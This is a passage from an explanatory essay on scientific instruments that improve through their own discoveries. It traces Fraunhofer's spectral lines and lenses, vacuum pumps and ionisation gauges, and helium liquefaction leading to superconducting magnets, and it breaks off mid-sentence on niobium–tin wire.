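# Scientific instruments that improve through the science they make possible

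## How an instrument can improve through its own discoveries

Scientific instruments extend what people can see and measure, or create conditions, such as extreme cold, in which matter behaves in unfamiliar ways. They improve through better workmanship, larger budgets and parts borrowed from industry, among other things. Sometimes researchers also learn a fact about nature with one instrument and use that fact to build a better one. Vacuum pumps, low-temperature equipment, particle accelerators, telescopes, microscopes and clocks have all improved in roughly this way. The pattern also interests people who study artificial intelligence, since AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors.

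An *instrument loop* is a sequence in which people use a finding made with an instrument to build a better one. It has four steps. First, an instrument reaches its *performance limit*, the smallest, faintest, coldest or most precise thing it can reach, together with the physical cause that stops it there. Second, work with the instrument yields a finding. Third, somebody uses the finding in a new design, a step called the *return link*. Fourth, the new design passes the old limit. Most discoveries never lead to a return link. For example, Galileo discovered four moons around Jupiter with his telescope in 1610, but knowing about them didn't help anyone grind a better lens.

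### Limits and units

The wave nature of light often limits the detail an optical instrument can show. Light's *wavelength*, the distance from one crest to the next, is about 400 nanometres (billionths of a metre) for violet light and 700 for red. Waves spread after they pass through an opening, as water waves do behind a gap in a harbour wall, and a lens is an opening. Even a perfect lens therefore turns a point of light into a small disc, and when two discs overlap too much, the two points look like one. The smallest angle a round lens can separate, called the *diffraction limit*, is about 1.22 λ/D radians, where λ is the wavelength and D is the diameter of the lens. For a lens 24.4 centimetres wide, in green light, this is about 0.57 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). A wider lens or a shorter wavelength gives finer detail.

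The lowest possible temperature is absolute zero, −273.15 °C, at which no more heat can be removed from matter. Physicists measure temperature from this point in kelvins, which are the same size as degrees Celsius, so a room at 20 °C is at about 293 kelvin. Because the scale starts at absolute zero, halving a thin gas's temperature in kelvins also halves the energy of its atoms' random motion. Less random motion usually means less noise in a measurement.

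An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten. Cooling from 4 kelvin to 0.004 kelvin is a gain of three orders of magnitude, although the temperature falls by less than 4 kelvin. Historians can also use factors of ten to compare how fast a refrigerator and a telescope have improved.

### How a finding gets back into a design

Discoveries can improve the instruments that made them possible in three ways. In one, engineers build a part that uses a newly discovered effect. For instance, some metals lose all electrical resistance when liquid helium cools them, and engineers now wind powerful magnets from them.

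An instrument can also improve when a theory explains its limit and shows a way round it. In the nineteenth century Carl Zeiss, who ran an instrument workshop in Jena, built microscopes by trial and error and could not predict how good they would be, so he asked the optics expert Ernst Abbe for help. According to *Optical glass and glass ceramic historical aspects and recent developments* (Hartmann, Jedamzik and Reichel, 2010), Abbe found that the main obstacle was the glass, because makers had too few types that differed in *dispersion*, the amount by which a glass spreads colours apart. The chemist Otto Schott then set out to melt the missing types, and the three men founded a glassworks.

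The remaining kind of discovery is a measured quantity that lets a maker calculate a design instead of finding it by trial and error.

A loop is *direct* when a finding improves the same kind of instrument that produced it, as when physicists corrected thermometers using laws of heat they had discovered with thermometers. It is *indirect* when the finding improves a different kind of instrument, which may later help improve the original one. For example, researchers used low-temperature equipment to discover that some metals lose their electrical resistance when very cold, and magnets made from such metals were later used in particle accelerators.

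An *outside input* is an improvement that comes from an industry, an army or a larger budget, and it can be mistaken for a loop. In 1954 Donald Stookey of the American company Corning accidentally overheated a piece of photosensitive glass and discovered glass-ceramics, some of which hardly expand when they warm. Hartmann and colleagues credit the material with much better telescope mirrors, but telescopes played no part in its discovery.

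A loop is real only if nobody could have built the better instrument at that time without the earlier finding. Otherwise, the finding was at most a convenience. We have to judge what would have happened without the finding, but evidence can help. A design cannot rest on a fact discovered later, so dates can rule a finding out. It also counts against a loop if rivals did just as well without the finding, or if the maker already had another method available. The answer may differ between parts of the same instrument.

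### Fraunhofer's lines and lenses

The work of Joseph Fraunhofer (1787–1826), a Bavarian glassmaker and optician, is compact enough to follow through every step.

His problem was that glass bends blue light more than red, so a simple lens focuses blue nearer the glass and surrounds every image with coloured fringes. Opticians reduced the fringes with an *achromatic* lens, which joins a converging lens of ordinary crown glass to a diverging lens of flint glass, which contains lead and spreads colours more. Flint glass was itself an outside input. According to Hartmann and colleagues, George Ravenscroft introduced lead oxide in the 1660s to make bowls, goblets and vases, and Chester Moor Hall realised about 70 years later that the two glasses together could cancel colour.

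The calculation is short. A glass has a *refractive index*, n, a number for how strongly it bends light of a given colour. The power of a thin lens (one divided by its focal length) is (n − 1)K, where K depends only on the curves of its surfaces. Powers add when two thin lenses touch, so two colours come to the same focus when

K₁Δn₁ + K₂Δn₂ = 0,

where Δn is the difference between a glass's indices for the two colours. The optician chooses the curves, and the right choice depends on the ratio Δn₂/Δn₁. An error in the ratio leaves colour in the image.

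Nobody could measure the ratio of dispersion between crown and flint glass well enough. In *Bestimmung des Brechungs- und Farbenzerstreuungs-Vermögens verschiedener Glasarten*, his paper on how various glasses bend and spread light, Fraunhofer complained that existing methods gave results that often disagreed badly. He had ground pairs of opposed prisms from crown and flint and adjusted them until the colour nearly vanished. A single pair gave consistent readings, but different pairs made from the same two glasses gave results that varied enough to cause problems in larger lenses. Measuring each colour separately would have been better, but the colours of a spectrum shade into one another, so there was no edge to measure from.

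So he tried to make separate colours himself. He placed six lamps behind narrow slits, 13 feet from a prism, so that each lamp sent a different colour towards a second prism in another house, 692 feet away. The second prism was made of the glass he was testing, and he measured the angles with a theodolite behind it, a surveyor's telescope on finely divided circles. To check from day to day whether the lamps had shifted, he used a sharp bright line between red and yellow that he had noticed in the light of every flame. The arrangement worked, and he published refractive indices from it to five decimal places.

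Fraunhofer then looked for the same bright line in sunlight. He let the sun through a narrow slit into a dark room, put a flint prism in front of the theodolite's telescope, and saw many dark lines instead. He counted about 574 between the two he labelled B and H. Kleppner (2005) dates this to 1814 in *The Master of Dispersion* and adds that William Hyde Wollaston had seen several dark features in 1802 with a prism too poor to resolve them. Newton had missed the lines because he let sunlight in through a round hole, according to High Altitude Observatory's *Joseph von Fraunhofer (1787-1826)*.

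The dark lines in the sun's spectrum gave Fraunhofer the sharp reference points he had lacked, because each stayed at the same colour whatever the prism was made of. He chose seven strong lines, B to H, measured the angle between each neighbouring pair six times, and could now give refractive indices to six decimal places. He did not know what the lines were; a finding can evidently go into a design decades before anyone understands it. He read his paper to the Munich academy in 1815 and it was published in 1817, but Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen did not explain until 1859 that chemical elements in the sun produce the lines, as Linda Hall Library's *Joseph Fraunhofer* (2018) recounts.

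The new figures showed why achromatic lenses always left some colour error. For one pair of flint and crown glasses, the ratio of dispersions rose from 1.90 at the red end of the spectrum to about 2.20 at the violet end, so no choice of curves could correct every colour. A better lens needed a pair whose ratio varied less. Fraunhofer melted a small trial batch of crown glass for this purpose and calculated that it would roughly halve the remaining error in a lens of the same focal length, from 1.00 to 0.52.

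Fraunhofer also used the spectral lines to test his glass. Before he knew of them, he had compared two pieces by cementing them together, grinding them into a single prism and checking that their spectra lined up. With the lines, he discovered that pieces which passed this check could still differ a good deal, even when they came from the same disc. He changed his melting process until a 400-pound pot of flint glass gave matching pieces from top and bottom. This formed a direct loop, because he also needed glass free of streaks to see the finer lines. English flint, he wrote, showed only the strong ones.

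### The Dorpat refractor and the test

The best-known product of this work was a telescope for the observatory at Dorpat, now Tartu in Estonia. Fraunhofer presented it to the Bavarian academy on 10 July 1824 in *Über die Konstruktion des, soeben vollendeten großen Refractors*. Struve, the observatory's director, reported in *Beschreibung des auf der Sternwarte der Kaiserlichen Universität zu Dorpat* (1825) that its lens had a clear opening of 9 Paris inches (24.4 centimetres) and a focal length of 160 Paris inches (4.3 metres). The workshop's largest earlier telescope had an opening of 17.6 centimetres, so the new one collected nearly twice as much light.

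Struve's new telescope was sharp as well as large. With it he measured a double star in Leo whose members stood 0.92 arcseconds apart, not far above the telescope's diffraction limit of 0.57. William Herschel had separated that pair only in 1783, with an improved 12-inch reflecting telescope. Herschel's catalogues listed 68 double stars of the four closest classes in a zone covering more than a sixth of the sky visible from Dorpat. Struve's earlier list had added 40, and the new telescope brought the total to 442. His complete survey, finished in 1827, listed 3,112 double and multiple stars, about 80 per cent of them new by the figures in Chaple (2014). According to Vilo's *Two Boys who Dreamed of Stars*, the world still had fewer than ten better telescopes in the 1880s.

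Fraunhofer could have built a good deal of the Dorpat refractor without the dark lines. *Fraunhofer and the Great Dorpat Refractor* (1967) gives part of the credit to Pierre Louis Guinand's process for making large, uniform discs of flint glass. Guinand had solved the main difficulty by stirring the melt in 1805, nine years before Fraunhofer saw the lines. The mounting didn't depend on the lines either. Its moving parts weighed over 2,000 pounds, yet Struve found that a pull of less than three pounds overcame the friction, and clockwork turned the telescope to follow the sky.

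Fraunhofer's lamps complicate the claim that the instrument improved through its own discoveries. They had already let him measure separate refractive indices for separate colours, though less precisely and with far more trouble than the dark lines in the solar spectrum did. The bright line in a flame might also have let him compare two pieces of glass in one colour. Even with better measurements, calculation alone was not enough. For one pair of glasses, he calculated a best dispersion ratio of 2.012, allowing for the brightness of each colour, but found by looking through actual lenses that a slightly lower ratio gave the clearest view.

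From 1817 anyone could read about the lines and use them, yet nobody in England could match the lenses. Kleppner reports that Michael Faraday tried to make comparable glass and failed, and that the British government later tried bribery, which also failed. The published finding was clearly not enough without the unpublished craft, but it may still have been necessary, which is what the test is meant to determine.

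The strongest evidence for this is the order of events in Fraunhofer's paper. Glass that had passed his older check proved uneven when he tested it with the dark lines, and the uniform 400-pound melt came afterwards. Such unevenness matters most in a wide lens. Without the dark lines, he could probably have made a refractor of roughly this size, but probably not one this sharp by 1824. The loop therefore explains the colour correction and part of the glass quality, while the stirring, the mounting and the money came from elsewhere. The money was helped by what Kleppner describes as an enormous market, because Europe was being surveyed accurately for the first time and armies wanted optics.

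The lines also led Fraunhofer into an indirect loop. To learn more about how light spreads, he wound fine wire across two parallel screws to make a diffraction grating, a row of narrow slits that sorts light by wavelength. Light of wavelength λ leaves the grating at angles θ given by sin θ = mλ/d, where d is the spacing of the wires and m is a whole number. By measuring the angle and the spacing, he calculated the wavelength of the line he called D to about one part in a thousand.

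Fraunhofer died in 1826, aged 39, and much of his glass-making skill was lost. Jackson notes in *Buying the Dark Lines of the Solar Spectrum* that Fraunhofer's employer, Joseph von Utzschneider, had an assistant write down the process at his deathbed but still could not reproduce the quality of the glass. Fraunhofer's type of lens, which combined crown and flint glass, brought red and violet light to one focus. Lenses that brought yellow light to the same focus as well had to wait until the 1880s, when Abbe and Schott had their new types of glass.

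## Vacuum pumps, gas discharges and electronic tubes

Fraunhofer discovered the dark lines and used them in the same workshop within a few years. The vacuum pump improved through a longer loop, which took about a century and led from physicists' discharge tubes to early radio tubes and then to a new kind of pressure gauge.

A vacuum pump removes gas from a closed vessel but never all of it, so its limit is the lowest pressure it can reach. Vacuum workers usually give this pressure in Torr. One Torr is the pressure of a column of mercury one millimetre high, and standard atmospheric pressure is 760 Torr.

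### From pistons to falling mercury

Otto von Guericke, the burgomaster of Magdeburg, built the first vacuum pumps in the 1640s, essentially by working water pumps backwards. Robert Boyle's improved pump, which Robert Hooke built in 1658–59, reached about 6 Torr. Hawksbee's two-cylinder pump of 1704 reached 1.9 Torr, and the pump that won first prize at London's Great Exhibition of 1851 reached 0.5 Torr, a twelvefold improvement on Boyle's in nearly two centuries. Redhead, in *History of Vacuum Devices*, attributes the slow progress to a lack of need. Most vacuum experiments were mechanical, and many were public entertainments, so a lower pressure would have made little difference.

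Physicists needed better vacuum pumps to study electric *discharges*, in which a high voltage drives a current through thin gas and makes it glow. In 1854 Julius Plücker, who was studying discharges at Bonn, asked his glassblower Heinrich Geissler for a pump that could reach lower pressures. Geissler replaced the solid piston with mercury, and his pump of 1855 reached 0.1 Torr. Ten years later Hermann Sprengel let drops of mercury fall down a glass tube, trapping gas between them and carrying it away. William Crookes and his assistant Charles Gimingham eventually ran seven such tubes together and reached about 2 × 10⁻⁵ Torr. Crookes also replaced the rubber joints with ground glass and heated the apparatus to drive gas out of its walls.

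Plücker's work on discharges gave Geissler a reason to build a better pump, but the pump's design did not use any facts about discharges, so none of this was yet an instrument loop.

The gauge that measured these pressures has a better claim. Nobody can read a mercury column to a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre, so in 1874 McLeod designed a gauge that traps a sample of the gas and squeezes it with mercury into a much smaller volume. By Boyle's law, pressure times volume stays constant if the temperature does. If the volume shrinks from V to v and the final pressure is P, the original pressure was therefore

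p = Pv/V.

Compressing the gas to 1/100,000 of its volume raises its pressure from 10⁻⁵ Torr to 1 Torr, which is easy to read. Boyle had worked out the law behind this while defending his air-pump experiments, although his best-known measurements used a bent glass tube and no pump. A gauge built two centuries later thus relied on knowledge from the first pumps. Redhead points out that the method misses vapours that condense when compressed, such as water, so the true pressures may have been higher than reported.

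### Cathode rays, X-rays and the electron

The molecules of a gas constantly collide. The average distance a molecule travels between collisions is its *mean free path*, λ, given by

λ = kT / (√2 π d² p),

where T is the temperature in kelvins, p the pressure, d the diameter of a molecule and k Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. For air at room temperature this comes to about 0.05 millimetres divided by the pressure in Torr. At Geissler's 0.1 Torr the mean free path is half a millimetre. At 0.00001 Torr it is 5 metres, much longer than a discharge tube.

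An electron is so small that it travels nearly six times as far as a molecule between collisions, or about 3 millimetres at 0.1 Torr. In a tube 30 centimetres long, it would hit gas molecules around a hundred times, losing energy and making the gas glow. But without gas there was hardly any current, because these tubes relied on charged gas molecules, or *ions*, to knock electrons out of the negative plate, the *cathode*. Experimenters needed a pressure low enough for electrons to cross the tube and high enough to keep the discharge going.

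Plücker noticed the first sign of *cathode rays* in 1859, a green glow on the glass near the cathode. His pupil Johann Hittorf found that a solid object in front of a pointed cathode cast a sharp shadow on the glass, so something was travelling in straight lines from the cathode. According to Faircloth (2013), in *Ion sources for high-power hadron accelerators*, Crookes, with his better vacuum, was the first to produce the rays without the surrounding gas glowing.

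Late in 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen discovered that a tube producing cathode rays also gave off a penetrating radiation, which he called X-rays. The fast electrons in cathode rays emit X-rays when glass or metal stops them abruptly. They must reach the glass or metal with most of their energy, so the gas in the tube cannot be dense.

Physicists still disagreed about what cathode rays were. Many in Germany thought they were waves in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, while others thought they were charged particles. Magnets and electric fields should both deflect moving charges. A magnet did bend the rays, but Heinrich Hertz had seen no deflection when he passed them between charged plates. In his April 1897 Royal Institution lecture, *Cathode Rays*, Thomson attributed Hertz's result to the gas left in the tube. The rays made the gas conduct electricity, and the gas then screened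 the rays from the charge on the plates. Thomson could show a deflection only in the dark space next to the cathode, where the gas conducted poorly.

Later that year he got the deflection between ordinary plates by pumping out more of the gas. The plates were 5 centimetres long and 1.5 centimetres apart, and two volts were enough to move the spot where the rays hit the glass. The best evidence for his explanation came at pressures just low enough for the effect to appear. The spot jumped when he connected the battery and then crept back, as it should if ions were slowly drifting to the plates and cancelling their field.

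Thomson could now compare electric and magnetic deflection. A particle of mass m, charge e and speed v, crossing a length l of electric field E, turns through a small angle eEl/(mv²). A magnetic field B over the same length turns it through eBl/(mv). Thomson adjusted the magnetic field until both angles had the same value θ, which gives

v = E/B and m/e = B²l/(Eθ).

The measured speed was roughly a tenth of the speed of light. The ratio of mass to charge was about a thousandth of the smallest then known, that of the hydrogen ion, and it did not depend on the gas in the tube. Thomson concluded that the particles were smaller than atoms and part of all of them.

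Perl, in *Certainty and Uncertainty in the Practice of Science*, concludes that the discovery of the electron depended on better vacuum pumps. This is right for cathode rays in general and for their deflection by an electric field, but less clear for their mass-to-charge ratio (m/e). Thomson also measured m/e from the charge the rays carried, the heat they produced and their curve in a magnetic field, none of which required electric deflection. He was neither the only physicist to measure the ratio in 1897 nor the first to announce a result, according to Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*. With a slightly worse pump, physicists would probably have measured the ratio anyway, but the main objection to the view that cathode rays were particles would have lasted longer.

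### From the lamp bulb to the vacuum gauge

The earliest type of electronic tube, now called a *diode*, was based on observations of lamps made before Thomson's discovery. According to the American Vacuum Society's *Vacuum Science & Technology Timeline*, Thomas Edison noticed in 1883 that current could cross the empty space inside a lamp from its hot filament. John Ambrose Fleming reported in March 1896, a year before Thomson's measurements, that such a lamp passed current in one direction only. In 1905 Fleming applied for a patent on the device as a detector of radio waves. The vacuum came indirectly from physics, since Edison's lamp works had adopted Crookes's pumping methods.

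Lee de Forest added a wire grid between the filament and the receiving plate in 1906. A small voltage on the grid controls a much larger current to the plate, so this *triode* can amplify a signal.

Hot filaments and better pumps also changed the X-ray tube. Lafferty (1981), in *Vacuum*, writes that the early tubes relied on leftover gas to produce their electrons, so current, voltage and pressure depended on one another. Radiologists often kept a series of tubes with different gas pressures to produce X-rays of different energies. In 1913 William Coolidge put a hot tungsten filament into a highly evacuated tube. The operator could then adjust the current separately from the voltage, which sets the energy of the X-rays.

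By then pumps could produce lower pressures than gauges could measure. In 1913 Wolfgang Gaede introduced a pump based on the behaviour of very thin gas, whose molecules hit the walls far more often than they hit one another. Molecules that strike a moving wall tend to pick up its motion, so a fast-spinning cylinder can sweep them towards an outlet. Saul Dushman used such a pump and measured a pressure of 4 × 10⁻⁷ Torr. Gaede and Irving Langmuir then independently developed pumps that carried gas away in a stream of mercury vapour. The McLeod gauge and Dushman's rotating-disc gauge were awkward to use and could not measure pressures below about 10⁻⁷ Torr.

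The solution was to turn the triode into a gauge. Otto von Baeyer showed in 1909 that this was possible, and Oliver Buckley described a practical version in 1916. In this *hot-cathode ionisation gauge*, a filament emits electrons and a positively charged grid attracts them. On the way, some of them hit gas molecules and turn them into positive ions, which a negatively charged plate collects. If the electron current is I₋, the ion current is

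I₊ = S I₋ p,

where S is the sensitivity of the tube. Strictly, the current depends on the number of molecules in a given volume, so the user also has to know the temperature. Lange, in *Gauges for ultrahigh vacuum*, notes that the early gauges looked much like ordinary radio triodes.

This completed an indirect loop. Pumps had made cathode rays and electronic tubes possible, and a tube now let engineers test better pumps. Knowledge of electrons was essential to the tube's design, which depends on electrons ionising gas.

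### The false floor at 10⁻⁸ Torr

In 1918 R. G. Sherwood used the new gauge to measure 2 × 10⁻⁸ Torr. For the next 30 years, hardly anyone measured a lower pressure. Alpert recalled in *Ultrahigh Vacuum* (1963) that the reading never fell below 10⁻⁸ Torr, however carefully people built the system and however long they heated the gauge to drive out gas. Most assumed that the pumps had reached their limit. Manufacturers published graphs in which pump speed dropped to zero at about 10⁻⁸ Torr, and some still did so in the 1960s.

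In fact the gauge was producing a false current. Electrons striking the grid gave off weak, or *soft*, X-rays, and some of these hit the ion collector and knocked electrons out of it. The meter responds in the same way to a negative charge leaving the collector as to a positive ion arriving. The false current depended on the electron current and not on the gas, so it added a fixed amount to every reading:

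measured pressure = p + pₓ,

with pₓ close to 10⁻⁸ Torr. Suppose an engineer improved a system from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰ Torr, a full order of magnitude. The reading would fall only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.01 × 10⁻⁸, which looks like no improvement at all.

In the 1930s and 1940s, physicists could track how the energy needed to free an electron from a metal changed as gas settled on its surface. Jousten, in *Ultrahigh vacuum gauges*, says the rate of this change pointed to pressures much lower than the gauges showed. Wayne Nottingham and P. A. Anderson had almost certainly reached such pressures but could not measure them definitively.

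By the late 1930s, engineers who made high-power radio tubes already had the explanation, which was that soft X-rays could knock electrons out of a tube's grid. Redhead writes that these engineers and the vacuum workers were closely associated but apparently did not communicate about it. At least ten years passed before anyone used the finding in a gauge.

Nottingham proposed the X-ray explanation in 1947. The old gauge had a filament in the middle, a grid around it and a large cylindrical collector outside. To test the explanation, Robert Bayard and Daniel Alpert at Westinghouse moved the filament outside the grid and replaced the cylinder with a fine wire down the centre. X-rays leave the grid in all directions, so few of them hit a wire 0.175 millimetres thick. Ions form mostly inside the grid, and the negatively charged wire still attracts a large share of them. The false current fell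 in proportion to the collector area exposed to the X-rays, as Nottingham's explanation predicted. The lowest measurable pressure dropped to about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ Torr.

In July 1950, the year Bayard and Alpert published, J. J. Lander of Bell Laboratories described another gauge that read more than two orders of magnitude below the old floor, according to Bell System Technical Journal's *Technical Publications by Bell System Authors Other Than in the Bell System* (1951). In the abstract, Lander also mentions measuring low pressures with a filament that collects gas and then releases it when flash-heated. Even without Bayard and Alpert, the false floor would therefore probably not have lasted much longer. But their gauge was simple, and most laboratories adopted it.

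### Clean surfaces and ion pumps

The new range, below roughly 10⁻⁹ Torr, became known as *ultrahigh vacuum*. It mattered most to physicists who studied surfaces. At 10⁻⁶ Torr, about 4 × 10¹⁴ molecules of air strike each square centimetre every second, and the surface of a solid has around 10¹⁵ atoms in that area. If every molecule sticks, a clean surface is covered in two or three seconds. At 10⁻¹⁰ Torr this takes about seven hours. Experimenters could now keep a metal surface bare long enough to study it and observe how particular gases attached to it.

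They needed these results to improve their own gauges. Alpert reported that below 10⁻¹¹ Torr, and sometimes well above it, reactions on the gauge's electrodes could produce as much current as the gas did. For example, electrons striking carbon monoxide on a molybdenum grid released oxygen ions. One measurement implied that the current from these ions could exceed the X-ray current even if carbon monoxide covered less than a ten-thousandth of the grid. Such reactions could be studied only with the best vacuum equipment, so improving the gauges now depended directly on research that this equipment made possible. According to Jousten, the remedy for users is to clean the grid by bombarding it with electrons and then keep the electron current high enough to stop gas from building up, while one later design moves the collector out of the grid's line of sight.

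Another discovery about gas and surfaces led to a pump. In 1858 Plücker noticed that some gases reacted with the platinum cathode of his discharge tube and formed deposits on the walls. "So we approach the absolute vacuum," he wrote. In 1937 Frans Penning built a gauge around a discharge in a magnetic field, which makes electrons spiral and gives them more chances to hit a molecule. The gauge had the fault of removing a noticeable amount of the gas it was measuring.

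Louis Hall put the fault to use on a large scale in 1958 with the *sputter-ion pump*. Ions from a Penning discharge strike a metal cathode, where some stay buried. They also knock out metal atoms, which form a fresh coating inside the pump that binds more gas. The pump has no moving parts, gives off no oil or mercury vapour, and can reach pressures below 10⁻¹⁰ Torr.

The century-long delay probably had several causes. Plücker's kind of discharge dies out as the gas thins, so the effect was of little use at low pressure until Penning added the magnet. Hardly anyone could have measured the benefit before 1950 either. This pump works by the effect, so the finding was necessary for it. The finding was less necessary for ultrahigh vacuum in general, because modern descendants of Gaede's molecular pump also reach 10⁻¹⁰ Torr.

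Lafferty, who had designed a sensitive gauge in 1960, thought that this run of new ideas had ended by about 1965. Research since then had improved the understanding of surfaces, he wrote in 1981, but had produced no basically new concepts for vacuum equipment. Engineers had used the results to refine existing equipment, and most of the recent improvements had made it more convenient and durable.

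One later development partly counts against him. Benvenuti, in *Extreme High Vacuum Technology for Particle Accelerators*, describes how CERN, the European physics laboratory, coated the walls of vacuum chambers with a thin film that absorbs gas, so that the chamber itself acts as a pump. Pumping along the length of the chamber in this way can reach the 10⁻¹⁴ Torr range. But absorbing gas with a reactive metal was an old idea, and the AVS chronology lists an 1881 patent for doing so in lamps. Progress in measurement has been slower. *A survey on issues and improvement of the standard for ultra-high vacuum* (Osada, 2025) still lists the reliability of ionisation gauges near their lower limit as an open problem.

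## From liquefied gases to superconducting magnets

Low-temperature laboratories relied on vacuum pumps in two ways. In 1892 James Dewar of London's Royal Institution demonstrated a flask with a vacuum between its two walls, which kept heat away from the cold liquid inside. Physicists also cooled liquids by pumping off their vapour, because a liquid boils at a lower temperature when the pressure above it falls. They made these liquids from gases, and each new liquid helped them make a colder one.

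### Cooling by expansion

Every gas has a *critical temperature*, above which no pressure will liquefy it. At the University of Leiden, Heike Kamerlingh Onnes built a cascade in which evaporating chloromethane cooled ethylene until it liquefied, and evaporating ethylene then liquefied oxygen in the same way. By 1894 the cascade was producing a few litres of liquid oxygen an hour (van Delft, 2011, *Heike Kamerlingh Onnes and the Road to Liquid Helium*). It could not liquefy hydrogen, because oxygen freezes at 54 kelvin, above hydrogen's critical temperature of 33 kelvin.

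*Joule–Thomson expansion* bridged the gap. Compressed gas flows through a narrow valve to a lower pressure, without taking in heat. As its molecules move apart they pull against their mutual attraction and slow down, which cools the gas. But molecules also repel one another when they collide, and in a hot gas this matters more, so the gas warms instead. For each unit of pressure lost, the temperature falls by

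μ = V(αT − 1)/C,

where V is the volume of the gas, C its heat capacity at constant pressure, T its temperature and α the fraction by which it expands per kelvin of warming. In an ideal gas αT is exactly 1 and nothing happens. A real gas cools only below its *inversion temperature*, where αT is greater than 1.

A gas cools when it expands through a valve only if it starts below its inversion temperature. *Basic Thermodynamics* (2015) gives the highest inversion temperatures as 761 kelvin for oxygen, 623 for nitrogen, 202 for hydrogen and 45 for helium. Air at room temperature therefore cools when it expands, but hydrogen warms unless something like liquid air has cooled it first, and helium must first be cooled with liquid hydrogen. A single expansion cools the gas only slightly, so in 1895 Carl von Linde and William Hampson independently designed machines that led the expanded gas back past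 the incoming gas. Each portion then reached the valve colder than the one before. Dewar liquefied hydrogen by this method in 1898.

### What helium would take

Kamerlingh Onnes planned his machines with the help of a theory by his friend Johannes Diderik van der Waals, who had described a real gas by

(p + a/V²)(V − b) = RT.

Here a stands for the attraction between molecules, b for the space they fill and R for the gas constant. Each gas has its own a and b, but both disappear if pressure, volume and temperature are written as fractions of their critical values. All gases then obey the same equation, a result called the *law of corresponding states*. A machine that liquefies one gas can therefore serve as a model for another, if both gases start at the same multiple of their critical temperatures. Oxygen at room temperature corresponds to hydrogen at about 62 kelvin, and pumping away the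 vapour above liquid oxygen cools the liquid to that temperature.

Nobody knew helium's critical temperature, and early evidence suggested it was discouragingly low. After failing to liquefy helium in 1905, Karol Olszewski in Krakow concluded that it must boil below 2 kelvin. Kamerlingh Onnes then saw compressed helium gas sink in liquid hydrogen, which seemed to imply that its critical temperature was also below 2 kelvin.

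To settle the question, he measured how the pressure of helium varied with its volume at fixed temperatures down to 14 kelvin, the freezing point of hydrogen. He wanted to find the temperature at which low-density helium obeys Boyle's law, which in van der Waals's theory is half the highest inversion temperature. He explained in his Nobel lecture, *Investigations into the properties of substances at low temperatures* (1913), that he could hope to liquefy helium by expansion if this temperature lay above 14 kelvin. By the end of 1907 he had put it at 23 kelvin and estimated the critical temperature at 5.3 kelvin. Van Delft (2008), in *Little cup of helium, big science*, calls the 23 kelvin an inversion temperature, but it fits the Boyle's-law temperature much better. Helium at 14 kelvin would start at 2.6 times its critical temperature, compared with 2.2 times for air at room temperature,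 so it would be harder to liquefy than air, but not hopelessly so.

Kamerlingh Onnes used the same law to calculate how much liquid hydrogen he needed and how long the experiment would take. On 10 July 1908 his team started with 75 litres of liquid air and made 20 litres of liquid hydrogen. They were on the last flask of hydrogen, and the helium had circulated 20 times, when the thermometer settled near 4 kelvin. A visitor suggested that the thermometer might be standing in liquid. Kamerlingh Onnes shone a lamp on the glass and saw the surface of about 60 millilitres of liquid helium. He later reached about 1.15 kelvin by pumping off the vapour.

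This was a direct loop, since Kamerlingh Onnes designed a refrigerator from measurements made with a refrigerator. He needed liquid hydrogen to liquefy helium, but he may not have needed the measurements. Dewar was trying to liquefy helium without them, and van Delft blames his failure on frozen impurities, a shortage of liquid hydrogen and a technician who turned the wrong stopcock and lost all the pure helium. With better luck, Dewar might have succeeded first. The measurements did give Kamerlingh Onnes good reason to commit his laboratory to months of purifying helium.

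### Superconductivity and the 100,000 gauss magnet

Kamerlingh Onnes studied the electrical resistance of cold metals partly because he wanted handier thermometers. He also wanted to test Lord Kelvin's prediction that electrons would freeze in place near absolute zero, making resistance infinite. In December 1910 he found that the resistance of platinum stopped changing below 4.25 kelvin. He attributed the remaining resistance to impurities and turned to mercury, which he could purify by distillation.

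The experiment on 8 April 1911 was mainly meant to test a new way of moving liquid helium into a separate vessel. Van Delft and Kes (2010), in *The discovery of superconductivity*, found the result in Kamerlingh Onnes's notebook, which recorded that the resistance of mercury was "practically zero" at about 3 kelvin. In October the team saw the resistance vanish within a hundredth of a kelvin, at 4.20 kelvin. No theory of the time could explain such a sudden change. Mercury mixed with gold also lost its resistance, which showed that purity didn't matter. In 1912 the team found that tin and lead were superconductors too, and these could be made into coils.

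A current in a coil produces a magnetic field, but in copper it also produces a lot of heat. Jean Perrin had proposed a copper magnet of 100,000 gauss, or 10 tesla, cooled by liquid air. According to *The discovery of superconductivity* (van Delft and Kes, 2011), it would have needed 100 kilowatts of power and at least 1,500 litres of liquid air an hour, and would have cost as much as a battle cruiser. In Chicago in 1913, Kamerlingh Onnes suggested that a superconducting coil about 30 centimetres across could produce the same field at modest cost, and wrote that this future "ought not to be far away".

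Heike Kamerlingh Onnes had already seen a sign that magnetic fields could destroy superconductivity. A straight tin wire carried 8 amperes before its resistance returned, but a tin coil carried only 1 ampere. He blamed poor joints. He expected any effect of the magnetic field to grow smoothly and stay small even at 100,000 gauss. But on 17 January 1914, he found that just 600 gauss destroyed superconductivity in lead at 4.25 kelvin.

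The reason is that lead, tin and mercury push a magnetic field out of their interiors, which takes energy. They stop being superconducting at the field B for which

B²/2μ₀ = g,

where μ₀ is a constant and g is the energy that each unit of volume saves by being superconducting. Because the field is squared, a metal would need a g about 28,000 times that of lead to keep out 100,000 gauss.

### Superconductors that let the field in

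A *type II* superconductor largely avoids this problem. Above a fairly low field, the magnetic field enters it in thin tubes, each with a core of normal metal, and the material between the tubes stays superconducting. At 10 tesla, nearly five billion tubes pass through each square millimetre. A current pushes the tubes sideways, and their movement wastes energy as heat. A good magnet wire therefore needs many defects in the material to hold the tubes in place.

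In 1930 physicists at Leiden found that an alloy of lead and bismuth stayed superconducting in magnetic fields of 2 tesla or more, but nobody made use of it. The first niobium-wire magnets, made in the 1950s, were weak. *Nb-Ti from beginnings to perfection* gives a field of 0.6 tesla for John Hulm's 1955 magnet and 0.43 tesla for one that Stan Autler described in 1959.

The breakthrough was a compound of niobium and tin. Researchers at Bell Laboratories found in 1954 that it became superconducting at 18 kelvin, but John Kunzler's group there did not test it in a strong field until 15 December 1960. To their surprise, it was still superconducting at 8.8 tesla, the strongest field their magnet could produce. The compound is too brittle to draw into wire, so the technician Ernie Buehler packed niobium and tin powders into a niobium tube, drew the tube into wire and then heated it to form the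 compound, as Tachikawa and Lee describe in *History of Nb3Sn and Related A15 Wires*.

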